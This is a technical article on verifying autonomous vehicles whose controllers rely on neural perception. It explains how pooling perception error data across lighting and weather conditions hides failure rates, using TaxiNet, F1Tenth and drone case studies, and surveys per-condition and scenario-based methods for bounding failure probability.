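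The perception data and the braking runs also differ in speed. The model assumes that YOLO11's detection probability at a given distance is the same at 6 m/s as at 20 m/s. Hard braking also pitches the car forward and tilts the camera, and the constant-speed runs contain no images taken during braking. The theorem does not cover such differences. The widened model still contained the observed result, but its range may have been wide enough to do so even if the detection rate had changed moderately.

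### Whether the bounds are useful

A range from 0 to 1 would have passed the same test at every bin width, so the method's value depends on how narrow its ranges are. Cleaveland and colleagues plot the ranges but don't give the numbers, and they call the ranges "quite conservative" for wide bins.

To see how much of the widening was necessary, they multiplied it by a factor between 0 and 1 in the synthetic experiment. At a factor of 0.7, the range still contained the observed safety probability. They present the factor as a way for users to express how much risk they will accept. But the theorem requires a factor of 1, so a factor of 0.7 that worked for one detector is not guaranteed to work for another.

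Both experiments use a car that would be too unsafe for the road. The CARLA car avoided a crash in only about a third of its runs, so any correct lower bound on its safety had to be low. The results therefore do not show whether the method could certify a braking system that is safe in 99.9% of runs.

A better detector would need much narrower bins relative to its error rate. Suppose its miss rate rises from 0.1% to 0.9% across a bin, with an average of 0.5%. The widening is 0.8 percentage points, so the model's upper limit on the miss rate is 1.3% even before accounting for sampling error. If a crash requires five misses in a row within that bin, the bound on crash probability is more than 100 times the probability at the average rate and about six times the probability at the worst true rate in the bin.

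Narrower bins would reduce this excess, but they would require many images. With 50 bins and an overall confidence of 95%, estimating a miss rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points takes over 50,000 independent images per bin, or more than 2.5 million in total, for a detector whose performance depends on distance alone. Cleaveland and colleagues suggest future work on better estimating how the detection rate varies within each bin. This would reduce the widening but not the number of images needed to estimate the average rate.

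## How pooling operating conditions hides failure rates

Most models have no variable for lighting or weather, so widened intervals still don't account for them. Engineers produce a pooled abstraction when they count the network's outputs over a mix of images from several operating conditions. This gives them a single table, whose error rates may not hold in any of those conditions.

### The pooled table as a weighted average

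Let *N*ₑ(*s*) be the number of images of state *s* taken in operating condition *e*. Dividing each condition's counts by its own row totals, as before, gives an abstraction αₑ for that condition.

Pooling adds up the counts first and divides afterwards, which gives

α_pool(*s*, *ŝ*) = Σ *w*ₑ(*s*) · αₑ(*s*, *ŝ*), summed over all conditions *e*, with *w*ₑ(*s*) = *N*ₑ(*s*) / Σ *N*ₑ′(*s*).

The weight *w*ₑ(*s*) is the share of images of state *s* taken in condition *e*. It depends on when and where the engineers collected data. If they record for ten sunny days and two rainy ones, sunshine gets five times the weight of rain, regardless of how often it rains where the vehicle will operate. A condition with no images gets a weight of zero.

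Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, use the same kind of formula for the errors of a laser-scanner detector, and point out that the mix of conditions in a recording campaign may differ from the mix in operation. If engineers know the operating mix, they can substitute its shares for *w*ₑ(*s*), but only if they have kept a condition label on every image, because merged counts cannot be separated.

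### TaxiNet in bright and dark light

Watson and colleagues made one of their two joint TaxiNet tables from bright images and the other from dark ones. They print four of the 15 rows and four of the 15 columns of each. Both printed tables are headed "Bright", but the caption identifies the right-hand one as dark. The figures below use only the printed columns, so they are shares of the images for which the network gave one of those four estimates.

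| True state | Correct, bright | Correct, dark | Correct, pooled | Bright share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | 964 of 1,056 (0.91) | 499 of 1,147 (0.44) | 0.66 | 48% |
| Centre, left | 233 of 239 (0.97) | 473 of 477 (0.99) | 0.99 | 33% |
| Centre, right | 258 of 262 (0.98) | 84 of 295 (0.28) | 0.61 | 47% |
| Near left, straight | 475 of 562 (0.85) | 125 of 1,094 (0.11) | 0.36 | 34% |

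When the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, the pooled table gives a 0.66 probability of a correct estimate. The network is correct much more often than that in bright light and much less often in the dark.

The network's errors on dark images are mostly in one direction. When the aircraft is centred and straight, the network outputs "centre, left" for 54% of the dark images and 4% of the bright ones. This bias explains why it recognises a left-pointing aircraft slightly better in the dark. In the pooled table, the strong bias in the dark looks like moderate unreliability in all conditions.

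Some of these errors are dangerous. If the aircraft is centred and pointing right, the output "centre, left" makes it steer further right, past the 35-degree limit, under the controller rules published in 2023. The network gave this output for 1 of 262 bright images (0.4%) and 23 of 295 dark ones (7.8%). The pooled rate is 4.3%, which is about eleven times the bright rate and little more than half the dark rate.

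Other errors do little harm. When the aircraft is near left and straight, the share of correct outputs falls from 85% to 11% in the dark, but the share of images that lead to the correct action falls only from 91% to 81%. This is because 765 of the 969 wrong dark outputs are again "centre, left", the combination in which, as noted earlier, the two errors cancel.

Pooling also makes lighting depend on position. The last column of the table shows that about 48% of the "centre, straight" images are bright, but only 34% of the "near left, straight" ones, so an aircraft in the pooled model is more likely to be in the dark after it drifts left. If the bright share had been 48% in both states, the pooled probability of a correct estimate at near left would have been 0.46 instead of 0.36. The mix of images therefore accounts for about a third of the apparent loss of accuracy between the two positions.

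### The effect on the computed failure probability

The 2023 study's overall heading accuracy of 69.99% lies between the accuracies for bright images (91.25%) and dark images (53.87%), as a weighted average must. If both studies used the same images, about 43% of them were bright.

Watson and colleagues then computed the probability that the aircraft fails during two consecutive stretches of 20 steps each, for three sets of starting positions. For each set, they assumed that the aircraft starts inside it with a probability of at least 0.9, and they took the worst case for the remaining probability.

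| Start | Bright | Dark | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | 0.030 | 0.551 | 0.307 |
| Centre, near left or near right, with any heading | 0.099 | 0.694 | 0.462 |
| Far right, with any heading | 0.215 | 0.613 | 0.399 |

From the nominal start in the first row, the failure probability is 18 times as high in the dark as in bright light. The true contrast is larger, because most of the bright-light failure probability of 0.030 comes from unfavourable starts that the calculation allows. The worst start fails with probability 0.221 in bright light and contributes 0.022 to the total. An aircraft known to start on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, fails with probability about 0.009 in bright light and at least 0.50 in the dark.

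The pooled result of 0.307 would lead an engineer to reject the system altogether. The separate results suggest keeping it off dark taxiways and improving the network's performance there. (Watson and colleagues caution against taking the absolute figures too literally, since the model is coarse.)

The figure of 0.307 is close to the average failure probability over bright and dark runs, which is at most about 0.33 if the light stays the same throughout each run and 43% of runs are bright. However, no individual run has a failure probability near that average.

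It is somewhat unclear how Watson and colleagues built the pooled model. They say it pools the data from both conditions, but also that it redraws the lighting at every step according to the overall frequency of bright and dark images. These descriptions would be equivalent only if the share of bright images were the same in every state.

### Conditions that last longer than one step

Even with the correct weights, a pooled model is still wrong because it applies the averaged table independently at every step. This treats day or night as if it were chosen at random before each image, when in fact darkness lasts for hours.

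Suppose a detector misses an obstacle with probability 0.01 by day and 0.40 by night, and half of all runs are at night. The pooled miss rate is then 0.205. Suppose also that misses within a run are independent given the time of day. The probabilities for three images are as follows.

| Event | Pooled model | True average over runs | By day | By night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three misses in a row | 0.0086 | 0.032 | 0.000001 | 0.064 |
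| At least one miss | 0.498 | 0.407 | 0.030 | 0.784 |

The true average probability of three misses in a row is (0.01³ + 0.40³) / 2, while the pooled model computes 0.205³. The pooled figure is too low by a factor of almost four because the pooled Markov chain has no variable for the time of day. One miss raises the probability that the run is at night from 50% to about 98%, so the chance of missing the next image is 0.39, but the chain still uses 0.205.

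The pooled model overestimates the probability of the other event, that a run contains at least one miss, because misses cluster in the night runs.

Pooling can therefore understate or overstate the average failure probability, depending on the property. If a failure requires several errors in a row, the pooled model understates it, and the gap grows with the number of errors required. For five consecutive misses, the average is 14 times the pooled figure. If a single error is enough, the pooled model overstates the average. In this example, both pooled figures are well below the night figures, so they understate the risk of travelling at night.

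A pooled model can even predict failures that would not happen in any one condition. The three-state vehicle discussed earlier leaves the road within three moves with probability *ab*(2 − *a*), where *a* is the error probability at the centre of the lane and *b* the error probability at the edge. Suppose that by day *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0, and that by night it is the other way round. The vehicle then never leaves the road in a run that stays within one condition. With equal shares, pooling sets both probabilities to 0.1 and gives a failure probability of 0.019. (If night falls during the run, failure is possible, so a model also needs rules for how conditions follow one another.)

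### A better network with a worse score

Pooling can also reverse a comparison between two networks. Suppose engineers test each network on 1,000 images, but with different mixes of lighting.

| Network | Bright images | Dark images | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 196 of 200 correct (98%) | 480 of 800 correct (60%) | 67.6% |
| B | 760 of 800 correct (95%) | 110 of 200 correct (55%) | 87.0% |

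Network A scores higher than network B in both bright light and the dark, but its overall score is almost 20 percentage points lower. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It arises here because both networks score lower on dark images, and most of A's test images were dark while most of B's were bright.

The reversal cannot occur if both networks are tested on the same mix of bright and dark images. With equal numbers of each, A would score 79% and B 75%. But test sets change between versions of a network. A team that finds a weakness at night will probably collect more night images, improve the network and add some of the new images to the test set. The pooled score may then fall even though the network has improved in every condition.

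The same can happen within one perception table, because the mix of conditions differs between states. A pooled table can show a higher error rate at the edge of a taxiway than at the centre, even if the network's error rate is lower at the edge in each kind of light.

### Why more pooled data do not help

More images reduce the sampling error in the pooled rate but do not separate the rates it averages. In the day and night example, 1,000 independent images give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.23 around the pooled miss rate of 0.205. With 100,000 images, the interval narrows to about 0.203 to 0.208. The pooled rate then looks more certain, but neither interval contains the miss rate for either condition, 0.01 or 0.40.

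An interval MDP built from such intervals has the same defect, because its worst-case miss rate is at most 0.23, while the rate at night is 0.40.

Separate tables solve this problem but need enough images of every condition. By the 3/*n* rule given earlier, showing that an error rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent, error-free recordings of the condition. The nuScenes data that Patel and Jung used for testing had 9 to 12 rainy scenes.

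### When pooling does no harm

Pooling changes nothing if the network has the same error rates in every condition. The error rates can even differ, as long as the probability of each action in each state is the same in every condition. In the near-left row of the TaxiNet table, these probabilities differ less between conditions than you would expect from the accuracies.

Pooling is also correct if the condition is redrawn at every step, independently of what came before, and if its probabilities in each state match the shares in the data. Random sensor noise behaves roughly like this, but daylight, rain, a dirty lens and a wet road persist from one step to the next.

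A third case is a quantity that adds up over images, such as the average number of missed objects per hour. Persistence doesn't affect this average, so a pooled rate is correct as long as each condition is weighted by how often it occurs in operation. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) reports an experiment that fits this pattern. The experiment chose the confidence score above which a detector's output counts as a detection, to minimise a combined penalty for misses and false alarms. Setting a separate threshold for each type of weather changed the penalty by no more than 3% compared with a single threshold.

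A single threshold for all weather was worse than separate thresholds at limiting the miss rate in each type of weather. Taylor and colleagues wanted the detector, YOLOv8x, to miss at most 20% of objects. With the single threshold, it missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the limit there in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. Setting thresholds separately for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4% in each.

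### Measured differences between conditions

A detector's performance can vary widely between operating conditions. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and at night. The standard detection score, which combines missed objects with false alarms, fell by 50% to 63% at night, depending on the detector. In fog it fell by 3% at most.

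A perception table needs miss rates instead of a combined score. The miss rates for YOLO11m, which had the highest score in clear weather, were as follows:

| Condition | Cars missed | People missed | People in the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 24% | 45% | 4,242 |
| Fog | 24% | 55% | 238 |
| Rain | 26% | 58% | 1,826 |
| Snow | 23% | 53% | 778 |
| Night | 40% | 64% | 829 |

The detector misses 51% of people when all five rows are pooled, but 64% at night. Night has little effect on the pooled rate because it accounts for only about 10% of the people in the test images. For cars, the detector performs about equally well in every condition except night, so pooling the other four would lose little information.

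Weather alone does not explain these differences. The clear images come from one data set and the rest from another, so the scenes probably differ in other ways too. Some object counts are also small. Every detector's score for trucks fell by over 70% at night, but the night images contain only 22 trucks.

Perception can be more reliable at night and in some bad weather than by day and in clear weather. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a system that missed 0.17% of objects at night and 0.67% by day. Its miss rate was 0.27% in heavy snow, 0.52% in clear weather and 0.72% in fog. Traffic signs reflect headlights, which may explain the lower rate at night. Clear weather made up 80% of the 221,068 recorded sequences, so the overall miss rate of 0.49% mainly describes clear weather.

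The effect of fog also varied widely between studies. It hardly affected the detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested, but it was the only condition in which Taylor and colleagues' single threshold failed. Fog density and object distance presumably matter, so "fog" may itself be a pooled condition.

A rule that works in one condition can fail in another even when the usual quality measures don't get worse. Patel and Jung set a threshold in clear weather so that, averaged over frames, at most 10% of accepted detections would be wrong. The measured share was 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. A standard measure of how well the detector's uncertainty separates right from wrong detections did not fall (0.844 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain). The result is tentative because it treats frames from the same recording as independent. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, they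 had too few to reach a conclusion.

Pooling conditions can also produce a limit that is too strict. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines how much sensor noise driving models can tolerate in six kinds of scenario. A single noise limit for all six was stricter than necessary in four.

### Misperception rates in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, developed a template for safety cases about perception in automated driving. It treats the probability of a dangerous series of misperceptions separately for each circumstance that affects perception, such as lighting or precipitation:

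P(*M* | *H*) = Σ P(*M* | *H*, *c*) · P(*c* | *H*), summed over all circumstances *c*.

*H* is a scenario in which a misperception could cause a crash, and *M* is a series of misperceptions long enough to cause it. This is a weighted average like the pooled table, but it averages the probability of the whole series in each circumstance instead of the miss rates. In the day and night example, this gives the true average of 0.032 for three misses in a row, whereas averaging the miss rates first gives 0.0086.

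The weights can come from sources other than the test images. Salay and colleagues suggest using weather bureau data for the frequency of rain and vehicle sales statistics for the frequency of car colours and shapes.

In their worked example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle and has up to 55 laser-scanner frames to detect it. They treat missing the vehicle in 14 or more frames as dangerous. They analysed crowded scenes separately because they expected more misses there.

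| | Other scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all frames | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Bound on the probability of 14 misses in 55 frames | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |

The detector missed slightly fewer cars in crowded scenes, but the upper limit on its miss rate there is much higher because there are only 67 such frames. The requirement of 14 misses magnifies this difference between the limits. After weighting, crowded scenes account for 89% of the combined bound of about 0.0001, although they make up only 3.5% of frames.

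If Salay and colleagues had pooled all 1,546 frames, the same method would have given a bound of about 0.00001, ten times lower than without pooling. Pooling would have hidden how little evidence there was about crowded scenes. If there had been as many crowded frames as other frames, and the measured miss rate had stayed the same, the bound for crowded scenes would have been about 800 times lower.

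Even the separate bound is probably too low, because it uses a normal approximation that is unreliable for three misses in 67 frames. The Clopper-Pearson method gives an upper bound of about 15% instead of 11%, which raises the probability of 14 misses in a crowded scene from 0.2% to nearly 4%.

The calculation also assumes that misses are independent within each circumstance. Salay and colleagues consider this reasonable for errors caused by precipitation but not for those caused by the surface of the car ahead. If a car reflects the laser poorly in one frame, it will do so in the next. Separating the circumstances therefore helps only if they include the persistent causes of error.

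*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) applied the template to the YOLOv5 object detector on camera images of streets. Its method sorted the images into ten groups by weather, time of day, type of road and image quality. It classed the detector as unreliable in two groups, one mostly of dark city streets at night and the other mostly of overcast city streets by day. Excluding both from the conditions in which the car may drive itself left 87% of the validation images.

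In the eight other groups, the bound on the rate at which the detector missed a car ahead was still 23% per frame. Salvi and colleagues weighted the groups by their shares of the data set, so this figure depends on the mix of images, just as a pooled table does. *CUBICS* (2026) argues that a single failure probability is rarely adequate for a machine-learning component. It therefore estimates performance in each situation separately from how often each situation occurs, and updates both estimates as operational data arrive.

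If nobody knows how often each condition will occur, the safety case can use the error rate from the worst one. Patel and Jung point out that a weighted average can never exceed its largest term, so an error limit that holds in every condition also holds for any mix of them. This works only if each condition in operation resembles its test data. They also report that ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, requires developers to identify and report cases where an AI system meets its safety requirements for only part of its possible inputs.

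Excluding a condition works only if the vehicle can recognise it. Salvi and colleagues assume a separate monitor does this. Taylor and colleagues tried to identify the weather from camera images alone, but their estimators could not reliably tell fog from other conditions.

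## Modelling each operating condition and the changes between them

A verifier with a separate table for each operating condition can compute one failure probability for runs in bright light and another for runs in the dark. But the light may change during a run, so the model also needs a rule for which condition applies at each step.

### Four ways to treat the condition

The model's state includes the condition *e*. The vehicle moves according to *P*ₑ, the transition matrix built from the table αₑ, and another rule determines the next condition. The three-state vehicle from the previous section shows why this rule matters. By day it errs with probability 0.2 at the centre of the lane and never at the edge, while by night it errs with probability 0.2 at the edge and never at the centre.

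| Treatment of the condition | What engineers must know | What the result means | Failure within three moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn once, then fixed for the run | The conditions, and their shares if they want an average | Average over runs, or the figure for the worst condition | 0 |
| Switches with known probabilities | The conditions and how often they change | Failure probability of a run with such changes | 0.0036 |
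| Chosen adversarially at every step | The conditions | Upper bound for any pattern of changes | 0.072 |
| Covered by one interval | The lowest and highest error rates | Upper bound for any error rates in that range | 0.072 |

For the second row, day and night are equally likely at the start, and the light changes after each move with probability *q* = 0.1. The failure probability is then 0.036*q* + 0.004*q*². At *q* = 0.5, day and night are equally likely before every move, regardless of the earlier light, and the formula gives 0.019, the same as the pooled model. A constant *q* makes the length of each night random, so a model of real nights would also need a clock.

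The adversary in the third row makes it day whenever the vehicle is at the centre and night whenever it is at the edge. Real daylight does not change this way, but, as in the earlier floodlight example, the resulting MDP gives a bound that holds even if nobody knows how the light changes.

The last two rows agree only because this network has two possible outputs. With three or more, an interval can be looser. Suppose outputs A and B both lead to failure. By day the network gives A 10% of the time and never B, and by night it gives B 10% of the time and never A. The failure probability is 10% in either condition, but the intervals also allow A and B to have a probability of 10% each in the same condition, which gives a failure probability of 20%.

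*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys models of this kind, in which an imaginary opponent called nature picks the unknown probabilities. The uncertainty is static if nature's earlier choices restrict its later ones, and dynamic if they do not. It is rectangular if nature can choose for each state separately. Interval models are usually rectangular, which makes them fast to solve, but the uncertainty caused by darkness is not, because darkness changes the error rates in many states together.

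To check a fixed controller against an unknown but constant condition, the checker analyses one Markov chain per condition and takes the worst result. This is easy compared with designing a controller for such a condition. Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, look for a single controller that performs well in every environment on a list, without being told which one it is in. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, note that finding the best memoryless controller of this kind is NP-hard even for two fully known environments. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) adds hidden states and gives each environment its own observation probabilities, which is equivalent to having one perception table per condition.

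### Scenarios and their summaries

Watson and colleagues combine the first and third treatments. They hold the condition fixed for a known number of steps and then allow it to change. A scenario is a pair (*e*, *H*), where *e* is the condition and *H* is the number of steps. For TaxiNet they use two scenarios, 20 steps in bright light and 20 steps in the dark.

The model has one failure state, which the aircraft never leaves. Raising *P*ₑ to the power *H* gives the probability of getting from any state to any other in *H* steps, and the result splits into blocks:

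*P*ₑᴴ = [ **A** **b** ; 0 1 ]

For each safe starting state, the matrix **A** gives the probability of ending the stretch in each safe state, and the vector **b** gives the probability of failing during the stretch. Together they form the scenario's summary. TaxiNet has 15 safe states, so **A** has 225 entries and **b** has 15, however long the stretch is.

If one scenario follows another, the summary of the pair is

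(**A**₁**A**₂, **b**₁ + **A**₁**b**₂).

The aircraft can fail in the first stretch, with probability **b**₁, or survive into some safe state and fail from there in the second. If the starting state is random, with distribution **x**, the failure probability is **x** · **b**.

Watson and colleagues give an example with two safe states:

**A** = [ 0.6 0.2 ; 0.2 0.7 ], **b** = [ 0.2, 0.1 ].

From state 1, the system fails during the stretch with probability 0.2. Over two such stretches in a row, the failure probability is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34 from state 1 and 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.21 from state 2. The matrix for both stretches is **A**² = [ 0.40 0.26 ; 0.26 0.53 ], and the entries in each row plus the failure probability from that state sum to one.

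Computing the TaxiNet summaries took 80 seconds on a laptop. Analysing any sequence of bright and dark stretches then takes a few matrix multiplications. PRISM alone took 482 seconds for one sequence of 64 bright stretches.

### The worst start and the safe starts

For the failure figures given earlier, Watson and colleagues assumed only that the aircraft starts in a given set of states, such as centred and pointing straight ahead, with a probability of at least 0.9. They wrote this assumption as linear inequalities on **x** and maximised **x** · **b** subject to them, which is a linear program that standard software solves quickly.

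The linear program also shows that the order of conditions matters. With the start just described, the worst-case failure probability is 0.323 for a bright stretch followed by a dark one and 0.368 for the reverse. If the aircraft may instead start anywhere in the three middle position bins, with any heading, these probabilities rise to 0.371 and 0.570. The controller can usually bring a badly placed aircraft back to the line in bright light before the dark stretch begins, but an aircraft that starts badly placed in the dark often fails before the light improves.

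With **b** already computed, the starting distributions that keep the failure probability at or below a limit ε are those with **x** · **b** ≤ ε. For two bright stretches and a limit of 0.05, seven of the 15 starting states qualify. In all seven, the aircraft is within 4.8 metres of the centre line, and if it is outside the centre bin, it does not point away from the line. In the dark, no starting state qualifies, because even the safest has a 0.265 probability of failure within a single stretch.

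### Bounds for sequences of unknown length

These calculations need a fixed sequence of scenarios. If the engineer does not know how many stretches there will be, or in what order, Watson and colleagues offer three proof rules. They are built from assertions of the form

{φ} *C* {ψ} {ε}.

This means that if the starting distribution satisfies the condition φ, the system fails during *C* with probability at most ε, and the distribution of the runs that do not fail satisfies ψ.

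1. If *C* takes φ to ψ with failure bound ε, and *C*′ accepts every distribution satisfying ψ and has failure bound ε′, then *C* followed by *C*′ has failure bound 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − ε′).
2. If *C* takes φ back to φ with bound ε, then *k* repetitions have the bound 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.
3. If several scenarios all take φ back to φ with bound ε, the same formula holds for any *k* of them in any order.

In the two-state example, let φ require that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The survivors satisfy φ again, so the second rule applies. Watson and colleagues give a failure bound of 0.15 for one stretch, but a system that starts in state 1 with probability 0.7 fails with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. Using 0.17, the rule gives a bound of 0.311 for two stretches, while the exact worst case is 0.301. For ten stretches, the bound is 0.84 and the exact worst case is 0.80.

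The difficult part is finding a φ that every scenario preserves. The search tries a value of ε, lets φ be the set of distributions that fail with probability at most ε in each scenario, and uses the solver Z3 to check whether the survivors always remain in that set. If they don't, it tries a larger ε.

For TaxiNet in bright light, ε = 0.01 works. For any mixture of bright and dark stretches, the published bound uses ε = 0.306.

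| Stretches | Steps | Bright only: 1 − (1 − 0.01)ᵏ | Any mix: 1 − (1 − 0.306)ᵏ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.010 | 0.306 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.020 | 0.518 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.049 | 0.839 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.096 | 0.974 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.395 | 1.000 |

The bright bound passes one half at 69 stretches and the mixed bound at two. Some of this growth is real, since a system that can fail in every stretch will eventually fail. The rest comes from assuming that each stretch starts from the worst distribution φ allows, although aircraft that survive one stretch mostly start the next in better positions. An aircraft that starts centred and straight fails within two bright stretches with probability 0.009, less than half the bright bound for two stretches.

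The mixed bound is close to the true failure probability for an aircraft that stays in the dark, which fails within two stretches with probability at least 0.50. The bound is loose when some stretches are bright, because it applies the dark rate to them too. For ten bright stretches, the third rule gives a bound of 0.974 and the second gives 0.096. An engineer who knows that most stretches will be bright can use the first rule with a different ε for each stretch, but still needs conditions that carry over from one stretch to the next.

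### Track segments as conditions

Watson and colleagues' second case study is a simulated car based on F1Tenth, a racing competition for model cars. The operating conditions are the types of track segment (left turn, right turn and straight), and they change the car's surroundings as well as its perception. A small neural network estimates the car's position and heading from 21 laser-scanner distances. The car fails if it hits the edge of the track or takes more than 30 steps to complete a segment.

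| Track | Start central and straight | Start on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Four left turns | 0.338 | 0.804 |
| Four right turns | 0.069 | 0.213 |
| Four straights | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Right, straight, straight, right | 0.060 | 0.203 |
| Right, straight, straight, left | 0.514 | 0.513 |

Each starting condition holds with a probability of at least 0.9, and the figures are worst cases over the remaining probability. Watson and colleagues conclude that the car might be acceptable on a clockwise track but needs more work before it drives anticlockwise.

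For a car that starts in the centre, a single left turn after two straights is riskier than four left turns in a row. The straights probably leave the car badly positioned for the left turn, and by then it hardly matters where the car started. A failure rate for each type of segment, without the matrix **A**, would not capture this.

For straights alone, the second rule gives a failure bound of zero for any length of track. For right turns and straights in any order, the smallest workable ε was 0.13, which gives a bound of 0.43 for four segments. With left turns included, the smallest workable ε was 0.74, which gives a bound of 0.93 after two segments and makes it useless in practice.

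All these figures assume a perfect mode detector. The controller uses different rules on each type of segment, and in the model it always receives the correct type. A real detector would sometimes mistake a left turn for a right one. Engineers could include such mistakes by treating the detector's output as part of the state estimate and recording its measured errors in the same table. The TaxiNet model does not need this assumption, because its controller follows the same rules in bright light and in the dark.

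### What splitting the data costs

Dividing the images among operating conditions leaves fewer for each table. TaxiNet has 398 test images of an aircraft on the far left. Dividing these evenly among three headings and two kinds of light leaves about 66 per row, and an error that never appears in 66 independent images could still have a probability of 4.5%. Two kinds of light, three of weather and two of taxiway surface make 12 conditions. Dividing the whole set of 11,108 images evenly among every combination of these conditions and the 15 states would leave about 62 per row.

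Someone also has to name the conditions in advance and label every image, which Watson and colleagues leave to a domain expert. The expert must decide which condition dusk belongs to, and moving the boundary between two conditions changes the error rates for both. An unforeseen condition has no table, and the third rule's "any order" covers only the listed scenarios.

The method also assumes that the condition and the discrete state together determine the probability of each estimate. If "dark" includes floodlit taxiways with a 10% error rate and unlit ones with a 70% error rate, the dark table pools the two and has the same faults as any other pooled table. Engineers can look for such differences by comparing error rates between recordings with the same label. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, that suggests the condition needs splitting again, which leaves even fewer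 images per table. The method models a few distinct conditions, and Watson and colleagues name gradual changes as future work.

### Partial pooling

A hierarchical model is a compromise between using one table for all conditions and using a separate table for each. It treats each condition's error rate as a draw from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the conditions together. The estimates for conditions with few images therefore also use data from the other conditions.

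Suppose the common distribution is a beta distribution with mean μ and strength κ. If a condition has *k* errors in *n* images, its estimated error rate is

(*k* + κμ) / (*n* + κ).

The other conditions count as κ additional images with an error rate of μ. With μ = 0.10 and κ = 50, an estimated error rate for clear weather based on 400 errors in 5,000 images stays at 0.080, while one for snow based on 6 errors in 20 images drops from 0.30 to 0.157.

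The hierarchical model's lower error estimate for snow is an improvement if the small sample of snow images happened to contain unusually many errors, but it is dangerous if the error rate in snow really is that much worse. The model's 95% range for snow is roughly 0.08 to 0.25, while the Clopper-Pearson interval from the snow images alone is 0.12 to 0.54. If the true error rate were 0.30, only the Clopper-Pearson interval would contain it.

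The model assumes that, before seeing the data, engineers had no reason to expect one condition to be worse than another. This is hard to defend when a camera has to work in the dark, though letting the expected error rate depend on a measured quantity such as brightness partly addresses the problem. The model also assumes a shape for the common distribution, and estimating its spread takes a fair number of conditions. With only bright and dark, the data provide very little information about κ. If these assumptions hold, the model's ranges are correct on average over conditions, but not necessarily for the worst condition, which usually matters most in a safety argument. Partial pooling therefore seems better suited to deciding where to collect more images than to proving a bound.

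### Verification over sampled environments

A hierarchical model treats conditions as draws from a distribution of a particular shape. It is possible to keep the first assumption and drop the second. Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, let the transition probabilities depend on parameters such as wind strength, and treat the parameters as random with an unknown distribution. They need only be able to draw samples from it. ("Scenario" here means one sampled environment, not a stretch of time as in the work of Watson and colleagues.)

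The method draws *N* independent environments, model-checks each one and records the results. Suppose an engineer does this for 300 randomly chosen days and notes the highest failure probability among them. The theorem says that, with confidence β, a new day will be no worse with a probability of at least

(1 − β)^(1/*N*).

For 300 days and 99% confidence, this is 0.985, so at most 1.5% of days exceed the recorded maximum. The formula does not depend on the number of states or parameters.

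If the engineer fixes the failure limit beforehand, some sampled environments may violate it. If 20 of 100 samples do, the second theorem of Badings and colleagues guarantees with 99% confidence that at least 62.2% of environments meet the limit. Because the limit is fixed in advance, the number of violations is binomial, so the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit also applies and gives a higher lower bound of about 69%.

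The main example is a drone that has to cross a valley in changing weather, in a model with 900 parameters and about 10,000 states. The drone must reach its target with a probability of at least 0.9. Based on 5,000 sampled weather conditions, this is possible on at least 90.6% of days, with 99.99% confidence, if all wind directions are equally likely. If wind from one direction is twice as likely, the figure falls to about 77%.

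This guarantee means that on at least 90.6% of days, some policy succeeds at least 90% of the time. The drone may use a different policy each day because it knows the weather before it starts. A vehicle with one fixed controller would need a stronger result. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) provides such a result for a single policy that does not need to know the parameters at run time, but the method still requires exact models of the sampled environments.

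For perception, each sampled environment would have its own table, estimated from a limited number of images. Schnitzer and colleagues handle both kinds of uncertainty together. For each sampled environment, they observe runs, build an interval MDP and compute a lower bound on the controller's performance. The theorem accounts for the possibility that a few of these bounds are wrong. They train the controller on one set of environments and certify it on another.

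With 300 environments for certification and 99% confidence, the chance that performance in a new environment falls below the guaranteed level is at most 2.7%, compared with 1.5% if the environments were known exactly. In a version of the drone problem, the guaranteed success probability was 0.7100, and the true lowest probability among the certification environments was 0.7110. In further tests, performance fell below the guarantee in 0.3% of new environments. Ignoring the ten worst environments can raise the guaranteed performance, but it raises the bound on the risk to 7.5%. These results used up to a million simulated runs per environment, far more than anyone could record on a real taxiway.

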